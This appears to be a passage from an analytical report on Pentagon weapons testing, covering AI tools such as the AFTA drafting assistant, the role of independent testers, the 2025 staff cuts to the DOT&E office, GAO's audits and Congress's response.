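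Such a gap in expertise is worrying in electronic warfare. Schmidt and Guertin describe troops who found out too late that an AI guidance system failed under jamming. Software can simulate jamming, but an officer who doesn't know how an enemy jams might accept a test that used the wrong signals.

### Designing trials and understanding models

The best public evidence that tools can save testers' time comes from trial design. Engineers at the Air Force Test Center use the AI Flight Test Assistant (AFTA) to draft test plans, hazard analyses and reports. *From weeks to minutes*, an article from the military's media service, DVIDS, describes an operational tester who used AFTA to generate test measures, the quantities that a trial will record and judge. The task used to take more than 20 hours by hand. AFTA produced a first draft in under two hours, with less than five minutes of initial human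 input.

These figures compare a finished product with a first draft. Jordan Conner, who leads AI implementation at the centre and created AFTA, says engineers still have to review everything and finish the work. DVIDS doesn't give the time this takes. AFTA would save about 75% of the labour if the review took five hours, but about 25% if it took 15 hours because the draft was full of subtle mistakes. The article also doesn't compare the quality of the measures with that of human-written ones.

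The tester built that workflow personally, and users can upload their own documents to guide the drafts. So the example shows an expert using software to do more. It is weaker evidence that a non-expert could do the same. Still, more than 800 people in the Air Force and Space Force are experimenting with AFTA, which suggests many of them find it useful.

Statistics is the easiest part of trial design to automate, while choosing what to measure is harder. Henninger listed the selection of "operationally meaningful performance metrics" among the challenges of testing AI. A language model can propose metrics, but someone who knows the mission has to reject those that reward the wrong behaviour.

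Researchers publish a lot about how AI models fail, so a current language model has probably been trained on descriptions of more attacks on image classifiers than most weapons testers have read about. Automated tools can therefore help most where a test team has plenty of military experience but little background in machine learning.

In an abstract for the ITEA forum, Rachel Brower-Sinning of the Software Engineering Institute explains that the developers who test a model may not have access to the requirements of the mission or the wider system. Operational testers may then discover a fault that takes new data and retraining to fix. The institute's tool, MLTE, includes a "negotiation card" that structures the discussion and helps developers and other teams agree early on what the model must do, but people still supply the military knowledge.

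### Thinking like an adversary

Henninger wants testers to go beyond ordinary cybersecurity checks and attack AI-enabled systems, for example by corrupting their data. She wrote that the Pentagon's certified red teams would need specialised training or new skills to do this.

Software does well at testing when it can easily try many attacks and check whether they succeeded, as the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did. Schmidt and Guertin suggest using generative AI to imitate enemy hacking and jamming. Henninger also wants tests to draw on the known tactics of real adversaries. Software can replay those tactics against every new version of a system.

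Unfamiliar tactics are harder to automate. But the Marines who hid from a robot under a cardboard box were not testers, which weakens the claim that only experienced testers have the necessary creativity. An experienced tester would still be useful for judging whether an enemy could repeat the trick in war.

### Validating simulations

Senator Ted Budd asked Henninger whether live testing would ever become unnecessary. She told the Senate Armed Services Committee that she did not foresee such a day and that, as a rule of thumb, testers should simulate "the things that we know" and use live tests for what they don't know. For the drone, a team might simulate how distance changes the size of a tank in the image, which is simple geometry, and use live trials to learn how soldiers respond to the drone's reports.

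The rule depends on knowing which things we know, and even experts can get that wrong. According to Schmidt and Guertin, the experts who planned the F-35's simulator began with an incomplete idea of what a credible simulator required, then abandoned the original design and started again.

Software can list the conditions in which a simulator has matched live results, but a person still has to decide whether a match in light rain justifies trusting the simulator in heavy rain. Schmidt and Guertin want the Pentagon to test and accredit its test tools as rigorously as the weapons it evaluates with them. That would be a lot of new work for people who understand both simulation and combat.

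Some systems are too large to test with live trials alone. Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* quotes Henninger on the Joint Fires Network, which links many weapons and sensors in the Pacific. A fully live test would need all of them available at once over a huge area, so she expects to combine live events with simulation. In such cases, the experts who validate the simulation may matter more than those who run the live trial.

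### Independence from the developer

Testers' independence depends on who employs them and who can overrule them, and a developer's own staff may be just as skilled as independent testers. Schmidt and Guertin argue that programme offices and contractors eager to deliver sometimes accept a greater risk of failure in combat to reduce the risk of delay. Guertin has both bought and tested weapons, which gives the argument some weight.

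The strongest evidence is the history of the test office. Senator Elizabeth Warren reminded the committee that Congress created the office in 1983 after the military tried to cover up serious problems with its weapons. For example, a single anti-tank missile could burn the crew of a Bradley fighting vehicle to death. Better test software would not have prevented the cover-up, because officials already had the information and did not want to share it.

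An automated tool has no career to protect, which is an advantage over an official who is worried about theirs. But people choose the tool's test cases and pass marks, and they can decline to publish its results. Henninger has promised that her office's civilian employees will check all work by contractors and federally funded research centres. If the office applied the same rule to a contractor's automated tests, it would need enough staff to examine how the tests work, and it now has far fewer staff.

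Independent warnings are also of little use unless people act on them. Warren said that officials ignored the test office's safety concerns about the V-22 aircraft and that two of her constituents died. She asked Henninger to keep the public as well informed as possible about such problems, and Henninger agreed "to the maximum extent possible".

By August 2026, in Henninger's first months as director, the office had removed its reports from public view. Readers now need a Pentagon-issued access card, even for reports that had been public for years, Terrill reported. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the documents. The fear is reasonable, since AI makes it much easier to combine scattered facts. But the removal makes it harder for outside experts to judge whether the office's growing use of automation is finding the important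 faults. It is not publicly clear who made the decision. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation from Hegseth.

### Skills, shortages and training

Few people have all the skills officials want. Henninger's list of those skills includes digital engineering, software, electronic warfare, AI, data science and space operations, and she wrote that the Pentagon competes with industry for people who have them. Schmidt and Guertin want to recruit testers fluent in coding, AI and military operations.

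The shortage strengthens the case for tools, because if the Pentagon can't hire an AI specialist for a programme, the only alternative to a tool is going without. A tank officer with a good red-teaming tool will probably find more faults in the drone's language model than the same officer without one, but may not notice when the tool has tested the wrong thing. A few specialists could address this by checking the tools for many programmes, but a mistake by one of them could then affect every programme.

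Henninger also said she would try to reinstate the T&E Cyber Center of Excellence, which recruited undergraduates about to begin their final year and trained them as cybersecurity testers. Schmidt and Guertin recommend new training courses, along with exchanges between agencies to pass on what experienced testers know.

Automation could make this training harder by removing the simple work that beginners practise on. A new engineer who drafts the drone's test measures by hand has to ask a platoon how quickly it needs a warning, and may discover that a drone can have a good average detection rate and still fail at dusk. If AFTA writes the draft and a senior engineer corrects it, the new engineer may learn neither of these things. The office would see the savings immediately, but might not notice the gap in training until its senior engineers retired and nobody else could review the drafts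 properly.

This risk is plausible, but the published results for AFTA measure hours, not what junior engineers learn. Much of the drafting is copying and formatting, which teaches little. Simulation might speed up training, because a beginner could study hundreds of simulated failures in a month instead of a handful on a range. Test offices could ask junior staff to write some plans unaided and then compare them with the tool's version, or to find mistakes a senior engineer has planted in an AI draft. Either exercise would use up some of the hours the tool saves.

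## Audits of the Pentagon's testing cuts

Exercises of that kind need senior staff with time to spare, and the Pentagon test office has had far fewer such staff since May 2025. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since examined what the office lost. Its findings are the closest thing to direct public evidence of what happens when a military cuts its testers, although the cuts were not designed as an experiment.

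### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth signed the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which allowed the office 30 civilian posts, no more than one senior executive and 15 service members. It required that civilians losing their posts receive notice within seven days. Hegseth also put the office's senior executives on leave immediately and chose Carroll Quade, then the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to run the office.

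Hegseth wrote that an internal review had identified "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder for the Pentagon to field weapons quickly. He did not name the functions or explain how cutting them would save money, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*.

The memo does not mention automation, AI or simulation. Hegseth argued that the office did unnecessary work, so he did not need to claim that software could take it over. He also did not list tasks for tools to do or set a measure of the office's performance, which makes the cuts a poor test of automation. The cuts probably made it harder for the office to automate, because Military Times reported that it lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, whose name suggests that it would have dealt with AI.

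Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office cost roughly $377 million a year to run, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. Civilian pay can explain only a little of the saving. If each of the 96 abolished posts cost $250,000 a year, the total would be $24 million, or 8% of the expected saving. Most of the rest presumably came from contracts.

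The memo ended the office's use of contract staff within seven days. The office could ask for some of them back after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that did technical analysis for the office, lost all its work for the office. CBS News reported that the institute's president told employees it could not sustain its staffing levels. Its researchers had studied how to test autonomous systems and helped write the 2025 paper on using generative AI in testing. The memo therefore removed some of the people best placed to build and check automated tools for the office.

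Staffing partly recovered while layoffs were still going on. The office issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, before a stopgap funding law paused federal layoffs in November. Yet by September it had 45 civilian posts, up from 30, according to Military Times. (The order's 30 civilians and 15 service members also add up to 45, but this is a coincidence, because GAO's count leaves out military staff.) GAO gives the civilian posts in each part of the office:

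| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

In its recovery, the office doesn't seem to have kept people mainly where automated tools are weakest. Software finds security flaws better than it does most other testing work, as DARPA's contest showed, but the office has restored nearly all its cyber posts. Land warfare, which would probably oversee the Army's armoured-vehicle drone, has only five of its 19 posts. The office may have had good reasons to put cyber and space first, such as the threat from China.

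### Why the staff counts differ

Early news reports described the cut as about half of the office, and later ones as about three-quarters. The figures differ mostly because reporters counted different things.

A defence official told reporters that the office had 94 staff before the order, of whom 82 were civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order left room for about 45 people, which headlines described as Hegseth halving the staff. All the losses fell on civilians, whose numbers shrank by 63% on this count, while the order allowed more service members than the 12 already there.

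GAO's count of authorised civilian posts, which includes vacant ones, fell from 126 to 30, or by 76%. People held 106 of the 126 posts at the time of the order, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). CBS News gave a different number, 118 civilians.

GAO's count of 106 filled posts is hard to reconcile with the official's count of 82 civilians. The counts may come from different dates, which would matter because many federal employees left in early 2025. One count may also include civilians on loan from the armed services, whom the order sent back.

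The posts in GAO's table for May 2025 add up to 89 instead of 126. Most of the missing 37 probably belonged to two directorates that the office abolished, one for emerging technologies and the other for military networks, space and missile defence. Neither has its own row in the table, although the space and strategic row may include some of their posts.

### Programmes per post

The office's oversight list, which names the weapon programmes whose testing it supervises, also shrank. According to GAO, the list had between 237 and 266 programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. POGO reports a fall from 251 to 152. The office issues new lists at irregular intervals, so GAO and POGO probably used lists from different dates.

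Dividing GAO's programmes by its posts gives a rough measure of workload:

*265 / 126 = 2.1 programmes per post before the cuts*

*173 / 45 = 3.8 programmes per post after them*

This is an increase of 83%. If the 89 posts in GAO's table are a better starting point, the earlier figure is 3.0 and the increase is 29%. That count leaves out posts that the office lost, but some of those may have had little to do with overseeing particular programmes.

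Both versions are crude. They count administrators along with action officers, count vacant posts as filled, leave out service members, and treat a fighter jet and a radio as equal amounts of work. The most serious omission is the contractors, who did much of the analysis. Including them would almost certainly show a larger increase in workload.

The number of programmes per post understates the strain on staff because the office also shortened its oversight list. With the original 265 programmes, each of the 45 posts would have had 5.9. The office told GAO that it had removed programmes for reasons including completed tests, cancellations and mergers, which would have shortened the list even without layoffs. In other cases, it decided that its oversight was no longer necessary. An understaffed office has an incentive to decide this, but it may also have been right about some low-risk programmes.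 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked Hegseth how much of the reduction was due to the staff cuts.

By the same ratios, the remaining staff could give each programme as much attention as before only if a tool cut the work per programme by 45%, or by 23% on the smaller baseline. The Air Force's drafting assistant might save that much time on drafting a set of test measures, depending on how long the review takes. But drafting measures is mainly a job for the people who run the tests. Action officers spend much of their time judging other people's plans and evidence, and nobody has published measurements of how much time a tool saves on that.

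### What GAO found in June 2026

GAO examined the office from January to June 2026, using staffing data, documents and interviews. It concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes left on its list. According to the GAO summary, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, and action officers described gaps in expertise. GAO also credited the reorganisation with making some processes more efficient.

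GAO checked the staffing data and judged them reliable. The evidence is weaker for the warning that troops are now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The warning is the opinion of action officers, although some news reports presented it as GAO's own conclusion. Action officers know the work best, but they had just lost most of their colleagues and had reason to want them back.

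The loss of access to data is easier to verify and matters more for automation. The Institute for Defense Analyses manages the Pentagon's raw test data under contract. The order stopped that contract, which disrupted the office's access to the data for about two months. That was roughly as long as the 60 days the office had to wait before asking for contractors again. Action officers were taking over their former colleagues' programmes at the time, so they needed the old records more than usual. An automated analysis tool would have faced the same disruption. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data.

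The office also lost some of its secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. Military Times reported that its former deputy directors were senior executives with roughly the standing of a two-star general. Action officers without supervisory rank took over those roles in addition to their own jobs. A general may find it easier to dismiss an action officer's objection that a test of the armoured-vehicle drone was inadequate. Better software could strengthen the evidence for the objection, but it would not give the officer a deputy director's rank.

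Oversight was already limited for programmes on the Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for building prototypes and fielding new equipment. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such programmes. The law does not name these programmes among the office's duties, and GAO asked whether it should.

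There is no confirmed case of troops receiving a weapon with a fault that the smaller office had missed, but this is only weak evidence that the cuts were harmless. Even if they were doing serious damage, GAO probably could not have proved it yet. Its audit ended 13 months after the order, and a weapon can take years to get from a test plan to combat. Auditors also relied on records, which would not include a fault that nobody documented.

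The audit also could not show whether automation can replace testers, because it did not compare people with tools. GAO set out to examine how the office's structure had changed and how this affected its oversight of major and other programmes. To estimate the damage from the cuts, GAO would have needed to know how many faults the larger office used to catch, and the Pentagon does not seem to have measured that.

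The Pentagon also did not evaluate the effects of its other staff cuts, which eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, around a tenth of the total (Noury, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*, 2026). GAO noted that the law requires an appropriate analysis before such reductions.

An earlier GAO audit, from December 2025, dealt more directly with automation. Its 13 recommendations call for both digital twins and earlier involvement of testers, so GAO was asking for more software and more of the testers' time shortly after the Pentagon had cut the number of testers. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had not carried out any by August 2026.

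### The audit of responsible-AI staff

In October 2026 GAO published its audit of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy were still incomplete in April. A council that lets parts of the department share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

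The division does not test weapons, and its posts were vacant rather than abolished, so this audit provides little evidence about the effects of cutting testers. It is relevant because inexperienced teams need advice on using automated tools. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the council's break they had run into problems that more collaboration could have helped with. The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs.

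### The case for the cuts

The armed services already run the trials and write the first evaluations, which is the best argument for a smaller office. A former senior defence official told Defense One that the cuts were therefore unlikely to make equipment less safe. The official would have worried more if the order had changed testing standards, which it did not.

Congress made such a change seven months later, when it exempted many new software programmes from initial operational testing. The official's reassurance therefore rested partly on standards that no longer apply to all weapons. Warren and Norcross also refer to the services reducing their own testing capabilities, but give no figures.

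A duplicate assessment is worth paying for if it catches mistakes that the first one missed. The office may catch such mistakes because its staff do not answer to the service that wants the weapon. It would help to know how often the office disagreed with the service and which of them turned out to be right, but neither Hegseth's order nor Warren and Norcross's letter includes such a count.

Another argument for the cuts is that oversight delays projects, and this may have influenced the decision. Unnamed sources said that leaders were angry about the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025). Officials feared that oversight would slow the project and raise its cost, then estimated at $175 billion. Anonymous accounts of motives deserve some caution,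 but if this one is right, automation would not have resolved the dispute, because the leaders would have been just as unhappy with software that found the same problems.

The cuts save a substantial $300 million a year, but that is small beside the cost of the weapons. Warren and Norcross warned that the cuts put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The annual saving is 0.4% of that sum, and a single avoidable redesign could offset it. However, the $74.5 billion is the amount of spending that the critics think needs oversight, not an estimate of how much the Pentagon will waste.

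### The critics' examples

Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, said that 30 people would not have the resources to do all the work the law requires, CBS News reported. Thirty was the original target, and the number of posts has since risen to 45. Other critics base their arguments mainly on history.

POGO cites the M16 rifle, which troops received without adequate testing and which then failed in combat. Its *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* also cites the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed in tests, and the Bradley fighting vehicle, whose survivability tests were unrealistic. These cases are good reasons to have independent testers, but they don't show how many the Pentagon needs, because the M16 failed in Vietnam before DOT&E existed and the other two cases helped persuade Congress to create or strengthen the office.

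At Henninger's confirmation hearing, Warren gave a more recent example, the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. She said that ignoring the office's warnings had led to the deaths of two of her constituents. Her statement alone does not establish this. She would need to identify the crashes, show what caused them and show that the office had warned about the same fault. She and Norcross cited the M16 and the Sergeant York in their August 2026 letter to Hegseth, but not the Osprey.

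Even if every step in this account is true, the Osprey example is weak evidence against staff cuts. If officials ignored a warning, the office had enough people to find the problem but lacked the power to get it fixed. More action officers might not have changed that. The example is better evidence against losing the senior deputy directors than against losing posts in general.

The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that the shorter oversight list no longer includes operational testing of the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, a tiltrotor like the Osprey that is due to replace some Black Hawk helicopters. The Army can still test the aircraft thoroughly, but the Pentagon's independent testers may not be there to disagree with the results.

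### The removal of public reports

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". A defence official told Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, that the office had moved the reports to a secure network for authorised staff.

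The files themselves stayed on the public site. POGO could still open them at their old addresses on 17 August, and it has posted its own copies. Hiding the links to old reports therefore did little to stop a foreign intelligence service from reading them, since it had probably downloaded them years earlier. Withholding future reports would protect more information, because an enemy could learn from a new report which weapons have faults now.

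The removal may also be illegal. The law governing the office does not expressly require anyone to publish its annual report, but POGO cites another statute that requires the Pentagon to post the reports it must send to Congress on a public website. POGO sees no clear way for a general desire for more security to override that requirement.

The annual reports let outsiders follow a programme from year to year and see whether testers were still finding serious faults. The report on fiscal 2026, the first full fiscal year after the order, is due to reach Congress by 31 January 2027. If the Pentagon keeps it from the public, outside researchers will have no report on a full year after the cuts to compare with earlier ones.

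### Congress's response

Congress has asked for evidence several times. A statement accompanying the act that funded the Pentagon for fiscal 2026 gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected its testing work. Military Times reported that the office had not done so by May 2026. In June the office told GAO that it was analysing its workforce and workload.

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 may reverse one of the changes. Section 212 of the House committee's version, as posted on Bill Sponsor, would require enough deputy directors to supervise the office's work and make all of them senior executives, but it does not set a number of action officers. Section 215 would create a digital directory of test facilities, which would help a team find a range for the drone but would not give the office its own store of test data.

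The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before. Both disputes were mainly about the war in Iran, not about testing. Congress had still not agreed on a final act by mid-November, and Legal 500 described a growing risk that it would fund the Pentagon for the whole year through a stopgap law. Such laws usually continue the previous year's spending, so the office might struggle to pay for more staff or new tools.

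Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised close oversight of the Pentagon. Warren and Norcross have already sent Hegseth a letter with 26 questions (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They asked for the analysis behind the $300 million estimate and for any studies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The Pentagon has acknowledged that the team took part in the internal review.

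One of Warren and Norcross's questions was how the office will measure its own performance, including in duties that automation and AI may supplement. They wanted answers by 26 August 2026, and no reply appears to be public. The office could begin with a small trial on old test plans whose flaws are now known. It could give the same plans to action officers working alone, to officers with an AI tool, and to the tool by itself, then count the flaws each found and the hours each took.
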